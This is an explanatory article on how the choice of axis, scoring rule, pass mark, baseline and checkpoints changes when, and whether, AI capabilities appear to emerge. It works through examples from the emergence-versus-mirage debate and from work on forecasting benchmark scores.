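# How the choice of reference frame shapes claims about when AI capabilities emerge

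## What does it mean to say when an AI capability emerged?

In AI research, emergence is the appearance of an ability that was absent in smaller models or earlier in a model's training. Some authors also require the appearance to be sudden or surprising. A claim of emergence usually places the ability at a point in model size, training or release history, such as 13 billion parameters, training step 1,000 or the version a company announced in April. Companies act on such claims. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), written for the AI company Anthropic, describes the skill of its model Claude Mythos Preview at turning software flaws into working attacks as a "step-change over previous frontier models" and gives this as a main reason for keeping the model from general release.

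Any date given for when an AI capability emerged depends on what researchers plot along the horizontal axis, how they score answers, what threshold they set, and what they compare the result with. Changing one of these choices can shift the apparent onset, and sometimes creates or removes it.

### Training, checkpoints and tests

A large language model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers start with random parameters and train the model on a large body of text. At each training step, an algorithm compares the model's predictions for a batch of passages with the tokens that follow, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make those tokens more probable. The error on one token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned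 to it. This is about 0.69 for a probability of 50% and about 4.6 for a probability of 1%. The pre-training loss is the average of these errors, so a lower loss means better predictions.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model at one training step, and nobody can test what the model could do between checkpoints. Pythia, a family of open models often used to study training, has unusually many. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, describe the schedule: one checkpoint before training starts, one at every power of two from step 1 to step 512, then one every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000, for a total of 154.

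A number called the seed determines a model's random starting values, so the same training setup with a different seed produces a different model. Baherwani and colleagues used ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The same ability appeared at different training steps in different runs, and in some of the smaller models it never appeared.

Scale means how large a model or its training is. Researchers measure it in parameters, amount of training text, or computation, counted in FLOPs (individual arithmetic operations). To test what a model can do, they give it a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. The chance level is the score that blind guessing would earn. It is 25% on questions with four options and close to zero on arithmetic problems where the model has to write the answer itself.

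### The 2022 definition

Discussions of emergence usually start from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Its graphs plot performance against training computation, and the typical curve stays flat near the chance level, then climbs well above it.

"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" lists abilities with an "emergent scale" for each. The scale for three-digit addition and subtraction is 13 billion parameters, based on OpenAI's GPT-3. The scale for a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences is 540 billion, based on Google's PaLM, because GPT-3 and another model, Chinchilla, did no better than chance even in their largest versions.

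Each entry in such a list records the smallest model that showed the ability, among the models that existed and had been tested. Wei and colleagues cautioned that the scale at which an ability first appears is "not an immutable property of the ability". On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests, GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters and Google's LaMDA with 137 billion scored near chance, while a PaLM model with only 62 billion scored above chance. Better training data may be part of the reason. The threshold for following written instructions fell even faster. An early method of training models to do this helped only at 68 billion parameters or more, but another team soon got similar behaviour from an 11-billion-parameter model with a different architecture. Training on human feedback later produced a 1.3-billion-parameter model that human raters preferred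 to much larger ones.

### Four claims in one word

A statement that an ability emerged can contain up to four claims: that the model has the ability (presence), that the ability appeared at a particular model size, training step or date (arrival), that it appeared all at once (sharpness), and that nobody could have foreseen it from what came before (unpredictability).

Authors tend to conflate different meanings of emergence. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) note in their survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, that researchers most often use the 2022 definition, which added unpredictability and the size of the jump to older notions of emergence. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) credits this definition to Wei and colleagues but says the abilities appear "suddenly", a word that is not in Wei and colleagues' one-sentence version. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, who argue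 that the choice of scoring rule produces many of the jumps, do distinguish sharpness from unpredictability, and they name these as the two properties that make emergent abilities interesting.

The claims need separate evidence. Three-digit addition illustrates this for presence and arrival. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) cites accuracies of 1% at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. Eight per cent is far above what guessing would achieve, so it is reasonable to say that the ability was present at 13 billion, as the 2022 list does. Someone who wants most of the sums to be right would say 175 billion.

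Sharp emergence is harder to establish than it looks, because developers train models in so few sizes. Rogers and Luccioni (2023), in *Position: Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes*, note that common sizes jump from 13 billion parameters to 70 billion, then to 150 billion and more, and that models in between would probably show a smooth rise. Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, grants that this may be so but replies that it misses the point, because performance is flat in smaller models and extending that flat curve would not have predicted the rise. Developers predicted GPT-4's loss on some tests from models trained with a thousandth of its computation. For other abilities, Wei writes, even the performance of a model trained with half the computation does not indicate that a rise is coming.

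Rogers and Luccioni object to that comparison. OpenAI knew in advance which quantity it wanted to forecast for GPT-4 and designed the training to make it predictable, whereas the failures come from BIG-Bench tests that nobody had planned for. The contrast between a thousandfold and a twofold gap thus partly reflects how hard people had tried to make the results predictable. Still, a flat stretch of scores gives a forecaster very little information.

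A forecaster may have more evidence than test scores, though. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) tracks a model's ability to continue a repeated sequence and an internal component known to form before it. In OLMo-2, an open model family, the component was in place after 1 billion tokens of training text, but the ability was still absent and didn't pass its threshold until 21 billion. In the earlier OLMo-1, the component was in place at 8 billion tokens and the ability passed its threshold at 12 billion. Watching the component would have given a forecaster notice of an ability that would have been a surprise from the test scores alone. A claim that a capability was unpredictable is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the evidence available for the prediction.

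Other uses of the word don't refer to a date. Rogers and Luccioni count at least four in the research literature, two of which are opposites: a property that a model has without being trained for it, and a property that it learned from its training data.

Krakauer and colleagues want to reserve "emergence" for a stricter sense from the study of complex systems. In this sense, a system shows emergence when it has reorganised so that a much shorter description, using a few large-scale variables, is enough to predict what it does. For example, engineers can predict the flow of water from bulk quantities such as pressure without tracking individual molecules. A sudden change is neither necessary nor sufficient for this kind of emergence. The performance of a program that starts to work only once its last component is in place jumps suddenly, but Krakauer and colleagues do not count that as emergence.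 By their standard, a benchmark curve cannot show whether an ability is emergent, because the evidence has to come from inside the network. Berti and colleagues adopt the same test and report that most of the 137 abilities catalogued by Wei and colleagues have not yet been tested this way. Most work that dates abilities uses a looser sense, in which an ability emerges when it was absent and is now present, and in that sense the choice of measurement matters most.

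### The reference frame

The speed of a passenger on a train depends on whether one measures it against the carriage or the ground. Similarly, when an AI capability emerged depends on the reference frame, which is the set of choices someone uses to date the change: the axis, the scoring rule, the pass mark, the baseline, and the reference set of checkpoints, models or tests.

Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, puts part of this into a formula. An "ability observable" is

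A(s) = average of m(M(s), x, y),

where M(s) is a sequence of models ordered by some quantity s, such as size or training time, x is a question from a stated distribution of tasks, y is its correct answer, and m is the scoring function. Zhao makes the model sequence, the task distribution and the scoring function all part of the definition. If one of them changes, the result is a different quantity, and there is no reason why it should rise in the same place.

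The axis is the quantity s, such as parameters or computation, and the way it is drawn. The choice of quantity changes how two DeepMind models, Gopher and Chinchilla, compare. Chinchilla has a quarter of Gopher's parameters, but DeepMind used about the same computation to train it. Wei and colleagues list both models as rising above chance on large sets of topics from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. The ability emerges at 280 billion parameters in Gopher and 70 billion in Chinchilla, but at 5 × 10²³ FLOPs of training computation in both. They conclude that emergence is best seen as a function of many correlated variables, and they also plot it against a measure of how well the models predict ordinary text.

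The scoring rule turns answers into numbers. It may give credit only for fully correct answers or also for partial progress. The pass mark is the score at which the measurer declares the ability present. It can be a fixed score, a margin above chance, or a share of the best score the model ever reaches.

A baseline is what a result must exceed to count as new. Anthropic compared Mythos Preview with earlier models and found a step change. The UK government's AI Security Institute also found a step up, but in a field where performance "was already rapidly improving", so part of the gain was on trend. Sceptics cited in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) compared Mythos Preview with a rival, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which matched it on a range of tests.

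The last element is the reference set, meaning the checkpoints, models or tests available to the measurer. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) dates the formation of internal components in three models of about a billion parameters, and acknowledges that its reference set limits those dates. It uses ten published checkpoints per model, and a finer series would separate changes that appear simultaneous in this one. Each model also comes from a single seed, so the dates describe "what these specific runs produced" and may not hold for the training recipe in general.

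### One curve, several dates

An invented example shows the effect of these choices without any noise. Suppose that a model's accuracy y on some test after t training steps is

y = t² / (t² + 1000²).

Accuracy starts at zero, passes 50% at step 1,000 and approaches 100%. It reaches a pass mark p at step t = 1000 × √(p / (1 − p)). With a pass mark of 10%, the ability emerges at step 333. With a pass mark of 50%, it emerges at step 1,000, and with 90%, at step 3,000, which is nine times as many steps as with 10%.

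Dating emergence to the moment when the curve climbs fastest avoids the need for a pass mark, but the date then depends on the scale of the horizontal axis. With steps spaced evenly, the slope is 2 × 1000² × t / (t² + 1000²)², which is greatest at t = 1000/√3, or step 577, where accuracy is 25%. On a logarithmic axis, each doubling of t takes up the same width, so the slope is the ordinary slope multiplied by t. That product equals 2y(1 − y), where y is the accuracy, and it peaks when y is one half, at step 1,000.

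| How one dates the ability | Step |
|---|---|
| Accuracy reaches 10% | 333 |
| First checkpoint above 10%, on Pythia's schedule | 512 |
| Steepest rise, linear time axis | 577 |
| Half of the model's best score, if training stops at step 3,000 | 905 |
| Accuracy reaches 50% | 1,000 |
| Steepest rise, logarithmic time axis | 1,000 |
| Accuracy reaches 90% | 3,000 |

One of the rows comes from the reference set and another from a relative pass mark. Pythia's schedule has checkpoints at steps 256 and 512 but none between them, so a crossing at step 333 first shows at step 512. Baherwani and colleagues handle such gaps by using the midpoint between the two checkpoints, which here is step 384. With a relative pass mark, the date depends on what happens later in training, even when the early part of the curve is the same. If training stops at step 3,000, the best score is 90%, and the model reaches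 half of that at step 905. If training stops at step 1,000, the best score is 50%, and the model reaches half of that at step 577.

The axis also changes how sharp the rise looks. Accuracy goes from 10% to 90% in 2,667 steps. On a linear axis that runs to step 143,000, this rise takes up less than 2% of the width and looks almost vertical. On a logarithmic axis from step 1 to step 143,000, it takes up more than 18% and looks gradual. The effect is reversed for a rise near the end of the range, which looks steeper on the logarithmic axis. Critics have objected to graphs of emergence by model size for this reason. Wei responded by redrawing the arithmetic results on a linear axis, where the jump between 7 and 13 billion parameters was still visible. Wei also noted that developers enlarge their models by multiples, so a logarithmic axis suits the way they work.

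The model is the same in every row of the table, and each date is a correct answer to a slightly different question.

### Whether the date moves, and whether the conclusion moves

An emergence date that changes with the reference frame can still be useful, depending on what someone wants to conclude from it. The model in the example had the ability by step 5,000 under every rule in the table, since its accuracy was 96% by then. Whether it had the ability by step 500 depends on the pass mark, so anyone who answers that question should say which pass mark they used.

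The choice of pass mark can also change which of two skills emerges first, though it doesn't always. Suppose the model has a second skill, whose accuracy at step t is t / (t + 1000). This skill starts sooner and improves more slowly than the original, reaching 10% at step 111, 50% at step 1,000 and 90% at step 9,000. It emerges before the original skill if the pass mark is 10%, at the same step if it is 50%, and long after if it is 90%.

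Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this on real models in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*. They gave 91 simple tasks, such as copying a string, forming a plural or translating a word, to successive checkpoints of models from four families, and dated each task to the first checkpoint that scored above a pass mark. The dates differed from model to model, but the order in which models passed the tasks was much more stable. With a pass mark of 80% accuracy, the average rank correlation between two models' orders was 0.81 across 45 pairs of models, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones. With a pass mark of 50%, it was 0.86 across 36 pairs.

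The agreement dropped when Liu and colleagues set the pass mark relative to each model's own best score on the task. The average correlation fell to between 0.50 and 0.53, and for some pairs it was below 0.1. They suggest that a weak model can reach half of its own low best score very early without being any good at the task. That is a sensible reason to prefer fixed marks, and the arithmetic of the invented curve supports the same choice. Still, the finding of a shared order applies to fixed pass marks. The order holds when the mark moves from 50% to 80%, but weakens considerably when the kind of mark changes.

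*The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) reports a result that held up better. A change in the geometry of a model's internal vectors came before the model learned a hard task. The step at which a model learned a hard task typically varied by 300 to 3,600 steps between seeds, but the internal change came first in all 54 combinations of hard task, model size and seed. Moving the pass mark anywhere between 30% and 70% did not change this. With a low pass mark, however, some easy tasks counted as learned before the internal change was complete.

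## How can the scoring rule turn steady improvement into a jump?

The scoring rule can make gradual improvement look sudden, as well as change the date at which a curve reaches a pass mark. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that this explains many of the jumps that researchers had reported as emergent abilities. In their account, a model's predictions improve steadily as it grows, but an all-or-nothing score produces a jump because it gives credit only for a fully correct answer.

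### From a smooth loss to a steep score

The argument starts from scaling laws, the regular curves that the loss tends to follow as developers enlarge their models. Schaeffer and colleagues assume for illustration that the loss per token is

loss = (N / c)^α,

where N is the number of parameters, c is a positive constant and α is a negative one, so the loss shrinks as N grows. Any other smooth decline would serve as well.

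Let p be the probability that the model gives to the correct token. By the definition of the loss, p = exp(−loss), so p climbs smoothly towards 1 as the loss falls towards 0. Now suppose that the correct answer is L tokens long and the test uses exact match, which scores 1 if every token is right and 0 otherwise. If each token has the same chance p of being right, regardless of the others, the chance that all of them are right is

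p × p × … × p = p^L = exp(−L × loss).

For an answer of ten tokens, the formula gives these scores:

| Chance of getting each token right (p) | Loss per token | Wrong tokens per answer, on average | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 90% |

Raising p from 0.5 to 0.8 removes three of the five errors in an average answer but adds only 11 points to the exact-match score. Raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 removes less than one error and adds 55 points.

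The third column approximates another scoring rule, the token edit distance, which is the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the correct one. It is roughly L × (1 − p), so it falls in a straight line as p rises.

Longer answers make the rise in exact match even steeper. To score 50%, a model needs a per-token accuracy of p = 0.933 if the answer has ten tokens and p = 0.993 if it has 100. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) proves that as an answer gains more parts, the rise is confined to values of p closer to 1 and occurs at a larger scale. For example, if the error rate per token shrinks with the square root of model size, an answer ten times as long needs a model roughly 100 times as large to reach the same score. Two tasks can therefore "emerge" at very different model sizes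 only because one has longer answers.

A multiple-choice question may need only one token, but its scoring rule still has a threshold. The usual score is 1 if the model gives its highest probability to the correct option and 0 otherwise. With two options, a model that raises the probability of the correct one from 0.30 to 0.49 still scores 0, while a further rise to 0.51 brings the score to 1. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares this kind of threshold to a hurdle. The height an athlete can jump grows gradually with training, but the chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle rises sharply once that height nears a metre.

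### Where independence fails

The formula p^L treats the tokens of an answer as independent and equally likely to be correct. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that neither is true of language models, but they keep the formula because its curves resemble the published ones.

How sharply exact match jumps depends on whether errors cluster. If a model has a probability p = 0.9 of getting each token right and its errors are independent, it gets 35% of ten-token answers fully right. If its errors always came together, so that each answer was either all right or all wrong, it would get 90% fully right, and exact match would rise no faster than p.

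In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) found one reason errors cluster. They gave models a dictionary that paired common words with numbers, named one word per turn, and asked for the running total. Most models did the first step almost perfectly, but by turn 15 the best model in this comparison, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its attempts. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per step would have taken 69 turns to reach that failure rate. Sinha and colleagues then varied the number of errors in the record of earlier turns. The more errors they planted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Models that reason at length before answering were largely unaffected.

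If one mistake makes others more likely, many of the errors that lower average per-token accuracy occur in answers that were already wrong. Using that average as p in p^L therefore underestimates exact-match accuracy.

In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) tested three models on eight repetitive tasks, including addition, multiplication and reversing a list, using about 200,000 prompts. They report that the formula that assumes independent errors "does not fit the empirical data well". They propose instead that small errors build up inside the model until they cross a threshold, so accuracy stays near 100% on short tasks and declines on longer ones. Their formula fitted most of the results but failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. They suspect that the model used different methods for numbers of different lengths, and their formula fitted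 once the prompt prescribed a method.

The right exponent may also be smaller than the length of the answer. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue that most of the risk of error in a long text lies in a few decisive tokens, perhaps 5% to 10% of the total. Their model combines other researchers' findings, and they have not fitted it to a benchmark.

Whether or not token errors are independent, exact-match accuracy can never exceed the accuracy on any single token, and on long answers it usually falls far below it. But exactly how steeply it rises with model size depends on whether the errors are independent. The formula p^L, where p is per-token accuracy and L is answer length, assumes they are, so it is a poor tool for calculating the size at which a particular ability will appear.

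### Three tests of the explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested their explanation on arithmetic, using four models from the GPT-3 family with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. After seeing two worked examples, each model multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers. Under exact match, scores for four- and five-digit answers stayed flat as the models grew, then jumped. Schaeffer and colleagues then scored the same answers by token edit distance, and performance improved steadily with size. As they had predicted, each extra digit in the answer cut the exact-match score by a roughly constant factor and added a roughly constant amount to the edit distance.

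The models' answers stayed the same, so only the scoring rule can have changed the shape of the curve. But four points are weak evidence that the curve is smooth, and the largest model is 26 times the size of the next largest. If something changed abruptly between those two sizes, this experiment could not show where.

For the second test, Schaeffer and colleagues used published BIG-Bench results, because outsiders could not query most of the models with claimed emergent abilities. They reasoned that if emergence were a property of particular models and tasks, it should appear under any reasonable metric. To look for it, they divided the gap between a model family's best and worst results on a task by the typical change from one model size to the next. A single large jump among small changes gives a high value. At most five of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics showed signs of emergence. Wei's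 hand-annotated list of emergent abilities included only four metrics, and two of them, exact match and the multiple-choice grade, accounted for more than 92% of the cases.

The 92% is hard to interpret without knowing how many BIG-Bench tasks use those two metrics. If most do, most claimed emergent abilities would appear under them even if the choice of metric made no difference. Google's LaMDA provides better evidence because BIG-Bench includes its outputs, which can be rescored. Schaeffer and colleagues rescored tasks on which LaMDA's scores jumped under the multiple-choice grade, using the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between the model's probabilities for the options and the correct answer. The jumps disappeared, although the tasks and models were the same.

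Chance may account for some of the claimed jumps. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about ten model families, which makes tens of thousands of combinations. Anyone who looks through that many curves will probably find a few that jump by chance.

For the third test, Schaeffer and colleagues tried to create emergent abilities in image-processing networks, where they knew of no reports of abrupt improvement. They trained small networks to compress and rebuild photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the share of photographs whose error was below a cutoff, some cutoffs produced a sharp jump. Networks that classify handwritten characters and digits showed similar jumps when the researchers gave credit only if a network classified every image in a group correctly. Miranda told AIhub, in *Are emergent abilities of large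 language models a mirage?* (2024), that this was like an intervention, in which they changed one variable and showed that it caused the effect.

The image experiments prove that a harsh metric is enough to produce a jump, but not that one produced every jump in language models. Schaeffer and colleagues explicitly say that such models may still have emergent abilities. Schaeffer went further in Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), saying of artificial general intelligence that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming". The three tests don't support that claim, because they show only that one can redraw the curves of existing models, which is easier than predicting the score of a model that nobody has trained.

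### Why a weak model can score exactly zero

Under p^L, a small model's score may be tiny, but it is never zero. Many published curves still start at or near zero, partly because the tests have too few questions to detect rare successes. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 0.1%. On a test of 100 questions, the chance that it gets none right is 0.999^100, or about 90%. The chance falls to 37% with 1,000 questions and to about 5% with 3,000.

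Suppose three models have true accuracies of 0.01%, 0.1% and 1%. On a test of 100 questions, all three will score zero about a third of the time, so a hundredfold improvement can look like a flat line. Exact match makes the curve steep, and a short test separately hides its lower end, so the rise seems to begin from no ability.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked this by generating more arithmetic questions. On the larger test, every model they tried scored above chance on both tasks, even under exact match.

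Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, asked the same questions many times. Their method, PassUntil, samples answers to a question until a set number r of them are correct, usually one or two. The score is r / K, where K is the number of answers sampled. If r is 1 and the first correct answer comes on attempt 20,000, the estimated success rate is 0.005%. They capped sampling at around 100,000 attempts.

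Hu and colleagues trained two series of models, from 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters. The smaller models had success rates of around one in 100,000, which an ordinary test would record as zero, and these rates rose steadily with size. On several tasks they followed the same kind of curve as exp(−L × loss) does when the loss obeys a power law. Hu and colleagues used the models of up to 1.5 billion parameters to predict how the largest one would do at writing short programs (HumanEval), reasoning about dates, and naming films from emojis:

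| Task | Predicted success rate | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, first series | 5.987% | 5.990% |
| HumanEval, second series | 4.402% | 4.279% |
| Date Understanding, second series | 0.352% | 0.346% |
| Emoji Movie, second series | 0.311% | 0.261% |

The paper's headline result, a deviation of only 0.05%, comes from the first row. The last prediction is off by 19%. Emoji Movie is a standard example of an emergent ability, so forecasting it from such weak models is impressive. But even the largest model named the film in only about one attempt in 400, so the forecasts cover the low end of the curve and stop before the steep part.

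Higher resolution also revealed that success rates rose faster than the formula allows on five of eight tasks that require a model to pick up an unnatural pattern from examples. Hu and colleagues prove that multi-step reasoning, which had seemed a likely cause, has the opposite effect. If every step follows the formula, the easy steps drive the early gains and the hardest step then slows improvement on the whole chain. They suggest that a model may contain several internal routes to an answer, with a better one taking over as the model grows. Their test of this idea was loose and used only 20 questions per task.

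Repeated sampling counts lucky guesses as successes, so PassUntil doesn't suit multiple-choice tests, and Hu and colleagues had to remove films whose titles were common words. It can also be prohibitively expensive. A single attempt at the UK AI Security Institute's simulated cyberattack costs roughly $3,000 to $5,000 with a frontier model, according to *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026). At that price, 100,000 attempts would cost at least $300 million.

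### What a change of scale preserves

A rescaling is order-preserving if a higher score on the old scale always becomes a higher score on the new one. Taking the logarithm of a probability preserves order, and so does raising it to the tenth power. Such a rescaling changes how far apart two models' scores are, and therefore the shape of the curve, but not which model scores higher.

One order-preserving rescaling of the score can turn any continuously rising curve into a straight line, and another can turn it into something close to a step. Anyone who calls a rise sudden therefore needs a reason to prefer the scale on which it looks sudden.

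An order-preserving rescaling of the scores leaves some features unchanged. If a larger model does worse than a smaller one, it still does worse after the rescaling. Wei points to tasks on which performance falls over several model sizes and then rises sharply, and no such rescaling can turn that pattern into a steady climb. The date of emergence also stays the same if one converts the pass mark along with the scores. For ten-token answers with independent tokens, 50% on exact match is equivalent to a per-token accuracy of p = 0.933, and a model reaches both at the same size. The date moves if the metric changes but the pass mark stays at 50%.

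On a real test, switching metrics can also change how models rank. Suppose model A has p = 0.9 on every question, while model B has p = 1 on half of the questions and p = 0.7 on the rest. Model A has the higher average p, at 0.9 against 0.85, but on ten-token answers A gets 35% fully right and B gets 51%. Raising p to the tenth power preserves the models' order on each question, but not necessarily the order of their averages.

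Van Adrichem and colleagues compared two rankings of seven models that correctly answered between 1.7% and 3.0% of a set of questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard academic test. One ranking used average success rate, and the other used how often a model succeeded at least once in k attempts. The rank correlation between them was 0.62 with k = 5 but fell to 0.05 with k = 50, which means the rankings were almost unrelated. Both are reasonable measures of capability, and the researchers conclude that there may be no single correct order.

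Multiple-choice tests also lose information when they compare the correct answer with the other options. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) tracked individual questions from twelve benchmarks across five model families. On ARC Challenge, a science test, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with training computation for about 90% of questions. Converting log-probabilities to probabilities left the rank correlations unchanged because it preserves order. Dividing the probability of the correct answer by the total probability of all the options cut the share of questions with a correlation above 0.75 to about 40%, and grading answers as right or wrong weakened the relationship further.

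The drop occurs because the score now depends on the wrong options too. A larger model may give more probability to the correct answer and even more to a particular wrong one. The Brier score did not reverse the drop, since it also depends on the wrong options. A continuous score can thus remove a jump from the average curve, as it did for LaMDA, without making results on individual questions predictable.

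### When only the right answer will do

Wei accepts that some abilities improve smoothly under another metric, but replies that exact match is often what users care about. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but giving it partial credit doesn't help test whether a model can add, and any rule for awarding that credit would be arbitrary. Edit distance, for example, would count one wrong digit in both 39 and 98, making them equally good attempts at 38.

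Miranda answers in the AIhub interview that schools do give partial credit. A pupil who forgets to carry a one loses some marks, but nobody concludes that the pupil can't do mathematics.

Whether exact match or per-token accuracy is the right score depends on what the answer is for. A bank account number with one wrong digit is useless, but a translation with one wrong word may still be useful. Windows on Theory argues that much reasoning is like the account number, because one wrong step can make all the later steps wrong. For such tasks, exact match is the natural score, and a model's usefulness can jump while its per-token accuracy rises slowly. That jump changes what people can do with the model, but it isn't evidence that anything changed abruptly inside it.

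Wei also argued that a smooth metric would be very valuable if developers could use it to forecast exact match, but that there was no substantial evidence at the time that they could. Wei and colleagues had warned in 2022 that exact match might make small, compounding improvements look like emergence. They had also found that the loss improved in models whose task scores were still flat, but they could not predict from this where the scores would start to rise sharply. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, made a similar point in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024). Li said that Schaeffer and colleagues don't explain how to predict which metrics will improve abruptly, or when, so the abilities remain unpredictable.

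Forecasting has improved since then, sometimes without relying on a smooth metric. A common method predicts a quantity such as the loss, then converts it into accuracy. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) argues that the errors of the two stages compound, and proposes predicting accuracy directly from training computation.

Van Adrichem and colleagues keep exact answers as the target but make the questions easier by giving models varying amounts of help, such as part of a worked solution, so that even weak models get some answers right. They then fit a single formula relating accuracy to training computation and the amount of help, and use it to predict how a larger model will score without help.

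They tried this on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, using models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOPs. For a model trained with 1,000 times as much computation, the forecast came within 3 percentage points of the actual score of 25.9%. A standard forecast from the same small models was 13 points too low. The most accurate version needs a stronger model to guide the weaker ones, and it works much better when several models are trained at each budget with different random seeds. Across several model families and three benchmarks, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

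A score can therefore rise steeply and still be predictable. Wei's remaining objection is that even the loss curve bends sharply on some tasks, such as transliterating words from the phonetic alphabet.

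## Do jumps remain when the score is continuous?

If a jump comes from all-or-nothing scoring, a continuous score should remove it. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* proposes testing this by rescoring the same models with a continuous measure, such as the log-probability of the correct answer. A jump that remained in the new curve would be evidence of a real discontinuity.

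Results from a handful of model sizes cannot show a strict discontinuity, so a test for jumps needs a rule for how big a step counts as one. Berti and colleagues object that the rule used by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo is very strict, because it requires the gap between a model family's best and worst results to exceed 100 times its typical step. If four models of increasing size scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the gap would be only 8.5 times the typical step of 10 points, although the last step looks like a jump. Berti and colleagues also point to tasks, including French-to-English translation, where scores rose sharply even with partial credit.

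### Ability plotted against loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested continuous scores on models they had trained themselves. They also plotted the scores against pre-training loss instead of model size or computation. Two models trained with the same computation can have different losses, depending on how developers divide that computation between parameters and text, so loss is a better sign of how much a model has learned.

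The study trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, and tested a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens. It also trained 28 models with between 300 million and 6 billion parameters on at most 500 billion tokens each. All the models used the same text mixture, tokenizer and architecture, so their losses are comparable. They were tested on six English benchmarks and six Chinese counterparts.

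On each benchmark, models of different sizes fell on roughly the same curve when their scores were plotted against loss. A small model that had trained for a long time scored about as well as a larger one that had reached the same loss sooner. On most tasks, the same results formed separate curves when plotted against computation.

On eight benchmarks, including trivia and reading comprehension, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then climbed gradually. These four were MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, the school math benchmark GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. A loss of 2.2 corresponds to a typical probability of 11% for the correct next token.

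None of the 28 shorter runs got clearly above chance on those four benchmarks, even with 6 billion parameters. The 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 3 trillion tokens did. The smaller model therefore had an ability that some larger ones lacked, which the 2022 definition, based on size, does not allow for. Du and colleagues propose a new definition: an ability is emergent if models with a higher pre-training loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. With chance performance set to zero, they write

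performance = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise,

where L is the loss, η is the threshold and f increases as L falls. For a fixed amount of training text, the loss depends on the number of parameters N roughly as L = L∞ + (N₀ / N)^α, where L∞ is the lowest loss that any size could reach and N₀ and α are positive constants. Setting L equal to η gives the size at which the ability appears:

N = N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α).

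A smaller model trained on more text can reach the same η, which helps explain why the size thresholds reported in 2022 didn't last.

The new definition doesn't require a jump. f can start at zero and rise slowly, so that the curve bends at η without a step. Du and colleagues' results are much stronger evidence that improvement begins at a threshold than that it is sudden.

### Three scores for the same answers

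To check whether the scoring rule had produced the bend, Du and colleagues scored MMLU and C-Eval in three ways: by accuracy, by the probability of the correct option, and by the Brier score. For one question, the Brier score is

(p₁ − y₁)² + (p₂ − y₂)² + … ,

with one term per option. Here p is the probability the model gives to an option, and y is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. The score for a test is the average over its questions, and lower is better.

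A model that gives each of four options a probability of 0.25 scores (0.25 − 1)² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.5625 + 0.1875 = 0.75 on every question. A model that is always certain of option A scores 0 when A is correct and 2 when it is not. If A is correct a quarter of the time, the model's average score is 1.5.

| Model's behaviour on four-option questions | Accuracy | Probability of correct option | Brier score |
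|---|---|---|---|
| Always certain of option A | 25% | 0.25 | 1.5 |
| Equal probability for all options | 25% | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.4 for the correct option, 0.2 for each other | 100% | 0.4 | 0.48 |

The second model has half the Brier score of the first, even though neither uses the question. Du and colleagues therefore treat 0.75 as the chance level and count only scores below it as progress.

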